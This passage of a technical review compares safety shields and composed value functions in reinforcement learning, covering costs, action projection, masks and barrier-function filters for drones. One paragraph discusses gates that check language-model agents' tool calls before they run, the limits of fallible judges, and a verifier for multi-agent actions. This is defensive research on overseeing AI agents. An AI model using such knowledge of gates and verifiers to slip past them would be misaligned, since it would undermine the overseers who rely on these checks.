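| Position | Shield for the pit | Shield for the cart | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the entrance | Enter or stay out | Enter or stay out | Enter or stay out |
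| Inside the corridor | Stop | Move on | No action |

Probabilistic shields don't solve the problem either, because each would calculate a risk of zero for entering the corridor when the true risk is 100%.

For shields, the remedy is to treat the inside of the corridor as a new failure state and work backwards again. In the second round, the algorithm blocks entering the corridor, so the only allowed action is to stay out. Corsi and colleagues repeat this step until every remaining state has an allowed action. They prove that the result is the least restrictive shield for both dangers together if each original shield was the least restrictive for its own danger. If an original shield blocked too much, the result would still be safe but could exclude useful actions.

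This problem does not arise between the cars of the platoon, because each shield restricts a different car's acceleration. Any choice from one list is therefore compatible with any choice from another.

The repair takes less computation than building a shield from scratch because the algorithm can ignore every transition that the intersection has already ruled out. In tests with a simulated vehicle, preparing the shields took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. The finest grid had about four times as many cells, and its shields took more than nine times as long to compute, excluding the time to build the model. Updates during operation took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds on average, and were up to five times faster than a new computation. This may still be too slow, since each simulation step represented only 0.1 seconds of driving.

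The robot also has to be safe from obstacles it hasn't seen yet. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the visible area as dangerous. The robot switches to a new shield only if it is in that shield's winning region, and otherwise keeps the old one. They prove that the robot never collides and always has an allowed action, as long as obstacles stand still and random disturbances stay within the model's bounds. The proof does not cover moving obstacles, which could enter the area that the old shield treats as free. In some simulations, the robot stopped making progress towards its goal.

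### What a new task or a new danger costs

A combined value function saves the most training when tasks change. With ten value functions, a designer can form 1,023 sums of one or more tasks without new training, and many more by changing the weights. The number of logical combinations grows even faster. With only four basic tasks, the algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues can express up to 65,536 conditions. A shield doesn't reduce this training, because each combination still needs a new policy, though that policy can learn behind the same shield.

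The comparison reverses when the set of dangers varies. Suppose five dangers can be present in any combination. A designer who can compute shields needs five of them, plus the repair step. With value functions, adding five avoidance terms can fail as it does in the corridor, and this is hard to repair because the designer can't tell from the values alone which state follows each action. Training one avoidance term for each combination of dangers is safer but requires 31 terms. If all five dangers are always present, one term is enough.

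| Change | Shield | Combined value functions |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of known tasks | Shield stays the same, but a policy has to learn the combination | No training |
| Entirely new task | Shield stays the same, but a policy has to learn the task | Train one value function and check that the penalty still outweighs the rewards |
| New danger | Change the labels and compute the shield again | Train the avoidance term again, with examples of the new failure |
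| New dynamics, such as a heavier load | Correct the model and compute the shield again | Train every value function again |

When a new danger arises, an existing policy can keep running behind the new shield without retraining, although it may perform worse. Adding the danger to the value functions requires examples of the failure, which may be expensive or harmful to collect. Leahy and colleagues' penalties let a user choose forbidden regions at run time, but only from regions for which the system has already learned value functions.

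A shield's model has to be built only once, so a designer with many tasks and a fixed, well-understood set of dangers has little reason to give up the shield. Composition has the advantage when nobody can write down the dynamics, or when a safety-relevant model would be too large even after splitting it.

### Shields for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, for example by sending email or moving money. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, models a gate that checks each tool call before it runs. The gate is an automaton with extra memory for data and counters, such as the total sent to each recipient each day. Ray proves that the gate can enforce a policy without blocking any compliant behaviour exactly when every violation shows up within a finite sequence of actions and the automaton can recognise it. The gate needs no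 search backwards from failure states because the model treats blocking a call as always safe, whereas a moving car may crash if its controller does nothing. The guarantee assumes correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal information. If a fallible judge answers them, the guarantee becomes only a statistical bound on missed violations. That bound requires the violations used for calibration to be representative of later ones, and meeting it may mean blocking every call. Data from runs without the gate can also be misleading, since blocking a call may change what the agent tries next. *VACS* (2026) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to groups of agents, with safety rules in a formal language and a verifier that checks a finite list of candidate actions at each step. It guarantees that no rejected candidate will run, but the list may not contain a correct action,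 and the shield abstains if the verifier approves none.

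## What does each method cost in task performance?

A safety guarantee alone does not make a method useful, since a robot can avoid falling by never moving. Enforcing safety usually reduces reward. Part of that loss comes from the constraint itself and would remain even with a perfect method.

### The price of the constraint and the gap beyond it

The loss in return due to a constraint is the difference between the highest return of any policy and the highest return of a policy that satisfies the constraint. The loss due to a method is the difference between that second return and the return of the policy the method produces.

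At the fork, a robot that always takes the short route has a task loss of 1 per trip. With a limit of 2% on falls, the best policy takes that route on 40% of trips and has an average loss of 2.2, so the constraint adds 1.2. If the robot must never fall, the constraint adds 2. The table shows how much more each method loses than the best policy under the 2% limit. The value functions use a temperature of 1 and a penalty of 100 for a fall, and the robust shield is given only a range of 3% to 8% for the risk of a fall on the short route.

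| Method | Trips on the short route | Average cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield with safety levels | 40% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Robust shield with safety levels | 25% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Shield that checks each action, ε = 0.02 | 0% | 3 | 0.8 |
| Sum of value functions | 4.7% | 2.91 | 0.71 |
| Average of value functions | 18% | 2.64 | 0.44 |

The comparison makes sense only for policies that satisfy the limit. A shield with ε = 0.10 lets the robot take the short route every time. The resulting cost of 1 is lower than that of the best safe policy, but the robot falls on 5% of trips. Lowering the penalty would narrow the gaps in the last two rows until the policy broke the limit.

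### When a shield costs nothing

An absolute shield with an exact model does not lower the best task performance a safe policy can achieve. It blocks only actions that could lead out of the winning region, and a policy that never risks failure would not take any of them.

Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proves a general version of this for safety filters, which are shields in the broad sense of any component that corrects unsafe actions. If the filter is permissive enough, a policy that is optimal with the filter in place earns the same long-run return as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, the filtered learners committed no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learners. Safety may still have reduced the achievable return in those tasks,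 since the unfiltered learners may also have fallen short of the best possible policy.

When the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, a shield that checks only the current choice must sometimes exceed the limit or lose reward, as the two rooms showed. A shield with safety levels can avoid both. In practice, shields lose reward because their models are too cautious, they restrict exploration, or the learner cannot tell which actions were corrected.

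### Models that forbid too much

If a model includes dangers that do not exist, the shield blocks harmless actions, and no amount of training recovers the reward they would have brought. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound this loss for their robust shield. Suppose every return lies between −B and B. Under some technical conditions, the best policy behind the shield loses at most 2Bw compared with the best policy within the limit, where

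w = e + ηH / (κ + ηH)

Here e is the error in the shield's estimate of the least achievable risk, η is the error in the transition probabilities, and H reflects how long runs last. The margin κ is the amount by which some very safe policy stays below the limit.

The fraction ηH/(κ + ηH) is the probability of following the very safe policy instead of the best one. Under the worst model that fits the data, the best policy may exceed the limit by up to ηH, while the safe policy stays κ below it, so mixing them in this proportion brings the risk back to the limit. At the fork, the best policy takes the short route on 40% of trips. If the risk there could be as high as 8%, its worst-case fall rate is 3.2%, which is 1.2 points above the limit. Always taking the long route keeps the rate 2 points below the limit. The robot therefore has to follow the safe policy with probability 1.2/(2 + 1.2), or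 37.5%, which cuts its use of the short route from 40% to 25%, as in the table.

The loss depends heavily on the margin κ. With η = 0.001 and H = 20, the fraction lost is 0.17 if κ = 0.1 and 0.67 if κ = 0.01. Small model errors can therefore remove most of the available reward in environments where even the safest policy comes close to the limit. For discounted returns, the bound has an extra term γᵀ, which accounts for switching after T steps to a policy that is safe under every model. Switching later shrinks this term but lets more model error build up.

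A shield without a model has a similar problem because it relies on a learned critic. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh keeps a near-optimal policy available, but the proof requires slack in the risk budget of up to 2Δγ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.05, the slack is 9.9, which is nearly the higher of the two cost limits in their experiments, 5 and 10.

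Continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor thrusts, are another reason a method may be overly cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers commonly replace the full set of safe actions with a convex subset, which has no gaps, because convex sets are easy to compute with. Suppose a robot facing a pillar can safely steer between 10 and 30 degrees to either side. A convex set can cover only one side, so if it covers the left and the goal is on the right, the robot has to take the longer way round.

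### Actions the learner never tries

A shield also limits what a learner can discover. If it blocks only dangerous actions, this usually helps, as in the drone tests described earlier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests an agent that crosses a slippery floor beside lava. With either of two shields, the agent reached a high reward early in training and committed few violations. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

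A shield reduces task performance when it is wrong and has to learn from the same experience as the policy. For example, the adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues could block the actions they most needed data on.

*RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that relies on a backup policy, which is trained only to avoid failure while the task policy learns the task. The shield lets the task policy act wherever the backup policy could still keep the risk of failure below a threshold. For example, if the backup policy cannot yet brake on a slope, the shield keeps the robot off the slope, even if the shortest route to the goal runs down it. As the backup policy improves, the permitted region grows towards the largest possible one. Until then, the task policy trains in a smaller region than the task requires, and it may have to unlearn a detour later.

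### Many proposals, one action

A learner can also lose reward when a shield corrects its actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Hanna Krasowski and colleagues, surveys and benchmarks methods that guarantee safety during training and deployment. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) summarises their three categories as masking, replacement and projection. Masking works like a pre-shield and replacement like a post-shield. Projection chooses the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed.

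Markgraf and colleagues report that the benchmark also showed performance problems linked to what they call action aliasing, where several proposed actions lead to the same executed action. Suppose a car can accelerate by between −3 and 3 metres per second squared, but near an obstacle any value above 1 is unsafe. Proposals of 1.5, 2 and 3 all become 1 and earn the same return. If the best acceleration is 0.5, a policy that proposes 2 gets no sign that a lower proposal would be better, because slightly higher or lower proposals also become 1.

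With several controls, unsafe proposals on the same line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set become one action. The learner can still tell proposals apart if they differ along the boundary. At a corner of the set, a wedge of proposals becomes one action, and the learner can't tell any of them apart.

Masking avoids aliasing because the policy never proposes an unsafe action. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) credits Huang and Ontañón (2020) with showing that masking preserves the convergence of policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to raise its return. For continuous actions, a program can sample from the safe set, but it needs a description of the set that makes sampling efficient, whereas projection needs only the constraints.

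### Shielding the environment or the policy

A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment. The policy then learns unsafe behaviour that works once the projection corrects it, but the learning algorithm doesn't account for the correction. The designer can instead make the projection the last layer of the policy, so that the learning algorithm calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues compare the two designs for actor-critic algorithms, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value.

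Let a be the proposed action, b = Φ(s, a) the projected one and θ the actor's parameters. For an actor that outputs a single action a = π(s), the two designs update θ along

environment: ∇π(s) · ∇Q(s, a)

policy: ∇π(s) · ∇Φ(s, a) · ∇Q(s, b)

where ∇π is the derivative with respect to θ, and the other derivatives are with respect to the action. For the car that proposes 2, both products are zero. In the first design, Q is the same for every proposal above 1, so its slope is zero. In the second, the executed action stays at 1 however the proposal changes, so the slope of Φ is zero.

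Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal value. In each, the state leads to a proposed action, the proposal is projected to a safe action, and the safe action leads to the next state. The designs differ only in which of these steps they treat as part of the policy. Projection leaves safe actions unchanged, so both designs allow any safe policy. Aliasing therefore does not lower the best achievable return, but it can prevent a learner from reaching it.

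They also show that the choice between the two designs doesn't matter for algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions at random and use a critic that scores states rather than actions. If both designs start from the same parameters, every update is identical.

The designs differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose actor outputs a single action and whose critic scores state-action pairs. A perfectly trained critic is flat outside the safe set, but a real one may keep a slope that leads the actor back. When the projection is part of the policy, its slope there is exactly zero, so the actor always lacks that guidance. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage in this design.

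Both designs have remedies. In the environment design, the reward can include a penalty of w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the policy design, the actor's training loss can include the same distance, but this pushes proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that learns the long-term sum of these penalties, which can move proposals into the interior. In each case the learner no longer maximises the task reward alone, which can make its final policy worse.

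### What the comparison found

The designs were tested on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each method had seven training runs. The table shows average returns for TD3, where higher is better. For the remedies, it shows the best of the settings tried.

| Task | Environment design | Policy design | Environment design with penalty | Policy design with best remedy |
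|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy design did clearly worse in three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts, and several of its runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the environment design but needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Small differences in the table mean little because the last column shows the best of eight variants, the column before it shows the best of four, and the returns in the navigation task had a standard deviation of around 20.

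For A2C without remedies, the two designs gave identical results, as the proof implies. Penalties strongly affected the return, but their weights were hard to set. On the pendulum, the return rose from −177 to −25 with a weight of 0.5 but fell to −156 with a weight of 2. In the navigation task, the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles, and every penalty lowered the return, from −19 without one to −56 at the largest weight.

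These experiments show that two learners with the same guarantee and the same safe set can differ widely in return. They compare methods only with each other, so they do not measure how far each falls short of the best safe policy. Markgraf and colleagues also cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often beat constant ones, a result that Bejarano and colleagues confirmed on real quadrotors in 2025.

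### An average that is always too high

Composition loses reward through the compositional optimism described earlier, in which each component value assumes that the robot will later follow that component's own policy. Haarnoja and colleagues turn this optimism into a bound. For two tasks at temperature 1, let Q_avg be the average of their soft value functions and Q* the true value function for the average of their rewards. Then

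Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a)

C(s, a) = γ E( ½ D(s′) + max C(s′, a′) ), with the maximum over the next action a′

D(s) = −2 log Σₐ √( π₁(a | s) π₂(a | s) )

D is the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the component policies, which measures how little they overlap. It is zero when they are identical and infinite when they share no action. The paper's lemma has D instead of ½D, which is also true but looser. The version above comes from its proof.

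The divergence comes from the value of the next state, s′. The averaged value function sets this to ½V₁ + ½V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the component tasks' soft values. A policy that follows the average gets only ½V₁ + ½V₂ + log Σ√(π₁π₂), and the logarithm is never positive. The shortfall is ½D, and C adds it up over the worst possible future.

Policies for two tasks can overlap well. A policy that pushes a cylinder to a given horizontal position works at any vertical position, so a second policy can control the vertical one. But a task policy and an avoidance policy differ most in the states where the constraint matters. Suppose the quickest way past a ledge is straight ahead. The task policy goes straight with probability 98% and left or right with 1% each, while the avoidance policy goes straight with 1% and to each side with 49.5%. Their overlap is 0.24, so ½D is 1.43. If they differed this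 much in every state, C would be 13 for γ = 0.9 and 141 for γ = 0.99.

Raising the penalty or lowering the temperature makes the divergence larger. To enforce a hard constraint, the avoidance policy must almost never go straight, but a good task policy almost always goes straight, so the bound is weakest when both policies work well.

Haarnoja and colleagues also show that the combined policy's loss is at most the discounted sum of C over the states it visits, which is 116 in the example with γ = 0.9. They describe this bound as probably quite loose, and their experiments support this. Deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical, but when the researchers merged value functions from DDPG, which learns deterministic policies, the cylinder ended 0.09 to 0.19 from its targets, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 after direct training. However, these tasks did not conflict,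 and the policies in the block-stacking experiment were similar for much of the movement, so neither test shows what happens when the components conflict.

### A passage that leads nowhere

A small example without an entropy bonus shows how bad the result can be. From state A, a robot can take a detour to the goal for a reward of −6 or enter a passage to state B for a reward of −1. From B, it can go forward to the goal for a reward of −1, but that route crosses a fatal ledge with a penalty of 100. It can also go back to A for a reward of −1.

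| Move | Task value | Avoidance value | Sum | True combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the passage at A | −2 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| Take the detour at A | −6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Go forward at B | −1 | −100 | −101 | −101 |
| Go back at B | −3 | 0 | −3 | −7 |

Each set of values is correct for its own task, but the task values are based on the robot going forward at B, and the avoidance values are based on it going back. The summed values are higher for entering at A (−2 against −6) and for going back at B (−3 against −101). The robot therefore walks between A and B for ever, without touching the ledge or reaching the goal.

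The best policy without the constraint has a cost of 2 and the best safe policy has a cost of 6, so the constraint adds 4, while the cost of the composed policy grows without limit. Increasing the penalty, averaging the two values, or taking their minimum does not change this. Choosing actions randomly would eventually get the robot to take the detour. If it applied the soft-optimal formula at temperature 1 to the same summed values, it would first make about 55 useless trips into the passage, on average.

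Adamczyk and colleagues extend the bounds to learning without an entropy bonus, for which Haarnoja and colleagues had no guarantee, and to more ways of combining rewards than weighted averages. With or without the bonus, the true value of a combination is at most the minimum of the component values for "and", and at least their maximum for "or". Without the bonus, the true value of a sum of rewards is at most the sum of the values. The sum can exceed the true value by at most C, which is the optimal value in an artificial task with the reward

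r_C(s, a) = γ E( Σₖ max Qₖ(s′, ·) − max Σₖ Qₖ(s′, ·) )

The first term lets each component choose its own best action in the next state, and the second requires them all to use the same one. In the passage, the components disagree only at B, so only entering the passage earns this artificial reward. With γ = 0.99, the reward is 1.95, and a robot that walks back and forth collects it on every second step. That gives a C of 98 and a lower bound of −100 on the value of entering. The upper bound is −1.99, and the true value is −7.9. The lower bound is therefore loose for the best policy, but it exactly equals the discounted return of the composed policy, which walks back and forth forever.

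A designer can sometimes detect the problem before running the policy. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023) shows that any estimate of a value function gives upper and lower bounds on the true one. The bounds come from comparing the estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the two agree everywhere, the estimate is exact. In the passage example, they differ by 1.95 for entering, which is the move that the sum overvalues, and agree everywhere else. The check needs the rewards and either a model or samples of the transitions, and when there are many states it can cover only some of them.

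The divergence correction of Hunt and colleagues learns the overestimate and subtracts it. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, generalise it from weighted averages to any function of the component rewards. They write the true value as the old estimate plus a correction K and prove that K is itself the optimal value function of another task. The reward in that task is the new reward minus the reward for which the old estimate was optimal. A learner can find K from stored data with relabelled rewards, so it may need no new experience, but it still has to train K. In the passage, this correction would have to subtract 6 from the value of entering and 4 from the value of going back.

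### Frozen and retrained policies

A shield doesn't solve the passage problem by itself. Suppose the robot has learned only the task and its values are now frozen. It enters the passage and tries to go forward at B, where the shield blocks the move and allows only "back". The frozen values at A still favour entering, so the robot walks back and forth, as it did with the summed values. A minimally interfering shield doesn't prevent this, because it blocks only unsafe actions and entering the passage is safe.

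Training behind the shield solves this. The learner can only go back from B, so the value of B becomes the value of A minus 1. If each update fully replaces the old value, the value of entering the passage falls from −2 to −4 after the first trip, to −6 after the second and to −8 after the third. The detour, worth −6, is then the better choice, and the robot has found the best safe policy. Training a new policy on the summed rewards would also find the detour, but it would lose the main advantage of composition and expose the learner to the ledge.

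Retraining works only if the update takes the shield into account. Q-learning sets the value of a move to its reward plus the highest action value in the next state. At B, that maximum must include only allowed actions. The value of "forward" stays at −1 because the shield never lets the robot try it. If the maximum included "forward", entering would keep its value of −2 and the robot would never leave the loop, however long it trained. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) restricts the maximum to allowed actions for a simulated flight controller, so that optimistic values cannot spread through blocked actions. A learner behind a post-shield can get the same result by also assigning the outcome of "back" to "forward", because it proposed "forward".

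## Can a shield and a combined value function be used together?

As the passage example showed, a robot that learns behind a shield needs the list of allowed actions both when it acts and when it updates its values. Soft value functions must be restricted to those actions at the same two steps, and the equations that impose these restrictions show that a shield is a special kind of avoidance term.

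### A shield as an infinite avoidance term

Let the mask M be a function that turns the shield's table into numbers:

M(s, a) = 0, if a is in allowed(s)

M(s, a) = −∞, otherwise

Adding M to a task's soft values and applying the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives

π(a | s) ∝ exp( (Q(s, a) + M(s, a)) / α ) = exp( Q(s, a)/α ) · exp( M(s, a)/α )

where ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a blocked one. The result is therefore the task policy multiplied by the mask and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the shield blocks the first, the others rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The temperature has no effect on the mask, because dividing 0 or −∞ by α changes nothing.

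A learned avoidance term goes into the same formula with different numbers. The table shows how much each source adds to the value of the short route at the fork, and the factor by which this multiplies the route's probability at temperature 1, before rescaling.

| Source of the avoidance term | Added value | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield whose model includes falls | −∞ | 0 |
| Absolute shield whose model leaves out falls | 0 | 1 |
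| Learned from an infinite penalty, with falls in training | −∞ | 0 |
| Learned from an infinite penalty, without falls in training | 0 | 1 |
| Learned from a penalty of 100, with the correct risk | −5 | 0.007 |

The two methods share one rule but differ in where the mask comes from and whether it is exact. A shield's mask comes from searching a model, which proves that every action assigned a zero is safe if the model is right. A learned mask comes from experience. In practice its penalties are finite, so it makes unsafe actions unlikely without ruling them out, and any error in the learned values changes how unlikely they are.

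### The soft Bellman equation with a mask

Adding the mask to finished values leaves those values unchanged, so they still count on futures that the shield will block. To remove those futures, the sum in the soft value function has to run over allowed actions only:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E( V(s′) )

V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / α ), summed over the actions a in allowed(s)

π*(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α ) for allowed actions, and 0 for all others

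These equations have exactly one solution if γ is below 1 and every state has an allowed action. Changing every next-state value by at most d changes the right-hand side by at most γd, so repeated updates converge to this solution from any starting values.

The solution is also the best entropy-regularised policy among those that use only allowed actions. To prove this, take any probabilities π over the allowed actions in state s. The last equation says that Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π*(a | s). Inserting this into the expected value plus the entropy bonus gives

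Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + α H(π) = V(s) − α KL( π ‖ π* )

where H is the entropy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other choice does better in that state. Applying the equation at every step of a run gives the total loss of any other policy π behind the shield:

V(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = α E( Σ γᵗ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π*(· | sₜ) ) )

The right-hand side is never negative. The proof also covers random environments, because both sides take the expectation over next states in the same way. An absolute shield with an exact model excludes no safe policy, so π* is the best soft policy under the hard constraint. If the model includes dangers that do not exist, π* is only the best soft policy among those the shield allows.

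In the passage example, with temperature 1, a robot with frozen task values makes about 55 useless trips before it takes the detour, compared with 0.16 on average with the restricted equations.

As with the fenced cliff, the entropy bonus leads the policy to avoid places where the shield blocks moves. A designer can remove this effect by replacing the bonus with a KL penalty for departing from a uniform choice among the allowed actions. But the robot then loses the extra distance from danger that made Massiani and colleagues' policies more robust to noise.

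### Guarding a soft learner

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, build a learner around such a mask and train it on recorded data and new experience together. They assume a known rule marks each action in each state as permitted or not, and that every state has at least one permitted action. The learner proposes an action, a guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one, and only the executed action enters the stored data. When the learner updates its values, it multiplies its policy by the mask and rescales the result, as above.

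The shield guarantees that the system obeys the rule at every step. This is a hard constraint only if the rule keeps the system inside the winning region, the set of states from which it can avoid crashing indefinitely, rather than only forbidding immediate crashes.

The convergence proof covers updates without an entropy bonus, which take the highest value among permitted actions. The training target differs in two ways. As printed, it subtracts the entropy term that the soft value function should add, so it would discourage randomness. It also assumes a different policy from the one the system executes. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rescaling gives the two permitted actions 0.75 and 0.25, while replacement gives them 0.9 and 0.1 if the 0.3 action is the nearest permitted one.

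Cai and colleagues tested the method on 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 steps of new experience per game. Its average score was 3.02, compared with 2.69 for the best competitor, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The medians were almost equal, at 1.25 and 1.23. On five games, they also compared the full method with a mask applied only when the system executed an action.

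| Game | No guard | Mask at execution only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 1,894 | 2,150 | 3,062 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 3,124 | 3,427 | 4,686 |
| *Q\*bert* | 10,217 | 12,386 | 14,627 |
| *Bank Heist* | 473 | 613 | 1,346 |
| *Hero* | 6,146 | 6,182 | 6,872 |

Another test removed one component at a time. In *Q\*bert*, removing only the restricted updates, which left the mask at execution, lowered the score from 17,464 to 13,478, slightly below the 13,867 the learner scored with no guard. *Breakout* showed the same pattern, but in the other four games a mask at execution alone scored higher than no guard. The scores support using the mask in both execution and updates, but they measure reward, not safety. The full method's scores also varied between tests (in *Seaquest* it scored 7,245 in the 26-game comparison), so comparisons are reliable only within one test.

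The paper measures safety by the number of steps before the first violation. When the learner replayed critical situations, the median was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the next best method. A guard with a complete rule would allow no violations, so either the guard was off during this test or its rule missed some cases.

### A behaviour policy as a mask

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* needs no list of permitted actions. As described earlier, it penalises departures from a behaviour policy that stays within safe states. The resulting policy is proportional to the behaviour policy's probability b(a | s) times exp(Q(s, a)/α), which is the same as adding an avoidance term of

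α log b(a | s)

This term acts as a finite mask on actions that the behaviour policy never takes. It would be −∞ for those actions, but the KL penalty is undefined when a probability is zero, so the method first mixes the behaviour policy with a small share η of uniformly random choice. Each of n actions then has a probability of at least η/n.

The paper's argument that smoothing does not affect safety holds during training, because the original behaviour policy collects the data and the smoothed one is used only in calculations. But the final policy is also calculated from the smoothed probabilities, so it can take actions that the behaviour policy never took.

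How often it does so depends on the values of actions the learner never tried. In the paper's grid-world test, these values stayed at zero. This did no harm because the only reward was +1 for reaching the goal, so zero was the lowest possible value. At the fork, where rewards are negative, zero would be the highest value. Suppose the behaviour policy always takes the long route, η is 0.01 and the temperature is 1. The short route then has a weight of 0.005 and an untrained value of 0, while the long route has a weight of 0.995 and a value of −3. The final policy would take the short route on 9.2% of trips.

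The paper proves that its version of the soft Bellman equation has a unique solution and derives the matching policy, but it assumes that the behaviour policy is safe. An engineer can write that policy by hand, train a network to imitate an existing controller, or fit a network to recorded safe runs. A fitted network may choose actions that lead out of the safe states, so the method uses it only to learn from the recorded data, not to collect more.

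In the grid world, a 4-by-4 frozen lake with holes, the method learned faster and more consistently than standard Q-learning on the same data. The other test was balancing a pole on a cart, where episodes ended at a lean of 12 degrees and any lean beyond 9 degrees counted as unsafe. With two possible actions, the method reached the best score on average across five training runs, while most of the competing methods failed or were unstable. With continuous actions, it learned steadily when the behaviour policy imitated a hand-designed controller, but performed poorly when that policy was fitted to recorded data, probably because the fit was imperfect. At the maximum return, its largest lean was smaller on average than that of the competing methods, but this average doesn't show how often the pole passed 9 degrees.

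### Several tasks behind one filter

A designer can also train several tasks behind the same shield and combine their value functions. If the environment is deterministic, it stays deterministic behind the shield. The tasks also share states, allowed actions and transitions, so the exact log-sum-exp rule for "or" still applies. That rule normally loses an infinite penalty unless every component value function has it, and all of them have it here.

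Continuous systems have no list of actions, so they need a filter instead of a mask. Song, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, combine such a filter with Todorov's composition rule to control teams of drones. They assume that the dynamics, the noise and the positions of the obstacles are known. For each obstacle, a control barrier function h is positive outside it and zero at its edge, including a safety margin. The filter accepts a control u only if

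expected rate of change of h under u ≥ −h(x)

so a drone may approach an obstacle quickly from far away but only slowly when it is close. Because the controls change the drone's speed and heading and not its position directly, the filter applies this condition to a second function, the rate of change of h plus h itself. The method has four steps:

1. Solve each component task by sampling many random paths, with a high running cost inside the obstacles.
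2. Replace each resulting control with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition.
3. Mix the filtered controls, giving each one a weight proportional to its desirability and to how close its target is to the new target.
4. Filter the mixture again.

The condition is linear in u, so if several controls satisfy it in the same state, their average does too. The last step matters when the components calculate their controls for states other than the drone's current one.

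### Does the mixed controller stay optimal?

Song and colleagues prove that a mixture of unfiltered controls is optimal for a suitable new task. They then mix filtered controls, which the proof does not cover because a filtered control no longer follows from the desirability function. Filtering before mixing, rather than after, can also change the result. Suppose the barrier condition requires a control of at least 1, and two components with equal weights give −1 and 3. Mixing them first gives 1, which already meets the condition. Filtering them first gives 1 and 3, which mix to 2.

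The new task in the experiments also differs from the one the theory solves. The component targets were at (35, 28) and (35, 14), and the drone had to reach (35, 21), halfway between them. Todorov's rule combines tasks with "or", so the combined final cost is low near either target. Because the final costs in the experiments rise in proportion to the distance from each target, the lowest combined cost between the two targets always lies at one of them, so an optimal controller for that cost would not aim for the midpoint.

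The simulated drone reached the midpoint, within an error range the researchers considered acceptable, probably because the mixture roughly averaged the two flights. Song and colleagues explain that the mixed control does not respond to the drone's new state, so it cannot correct errors and is sensitive to noise. They also note that the desirability function depends on time in their problems and that their method cannot combine it over time. To get good results, they ran several simulations and selected the best control for each drone.

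The filter improved safety in their simulations. In ten runs with a single drone, the unfiltered controller did not always avoid the lowest obstacle, but the filtered one always kept a margin. In ten runs with a team of three, one unfiltered drone sometimes hit an obstacle, but the filtered drones kept more than the required distance from obstacles. A team of five, flying with mixed and filtered controls, avoided the obstacles and ended near the new target. Ten runs without a collision are too few to show that collisions are rare.

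The paper claims that the filter keeps the drones safe with probability one. Its proof relies on the type of theorem that So, Clark and Fan refuted with their counterexample of a randomly moving particle. The filter also doesn't limit the strength of the control, as a real motor would.

### Safety as part of the state

A filter corrects each control separately, so it cannot plan ahead. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Embedded Stochastic Optimal Control of Networked Multi-Agent Systems via Barrier States*, argue that this can reduce performance, and that a filter reacts to a constraint only when the system comes near it. They instead add a variable to the state, the barrier state z, which grows without limit as the system approaches an obstacle. With h as before, z follows 1/h up to a constant. If h is the distance from a wall in metres, 1/h is 1 at 1 metre and 100 at 1 centimetre.

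Without noise, and with y = z + β₀, where β₀ is that constant, the barrier state changes at the rate

dz/dt = −y² · dh/dt − μ ( h y² − y )

When y equals 1/h, the last bracket is zero and the first term is the exact rate of change of 1/h. If y drifts slightly above 1/h, the bracket becomes positive and the constant μ pulls y back down. The controller then solves an ordinary optimal control problem on the larger state. If z starts at the correct value and stays finite, h stays positive and the solution is safe.

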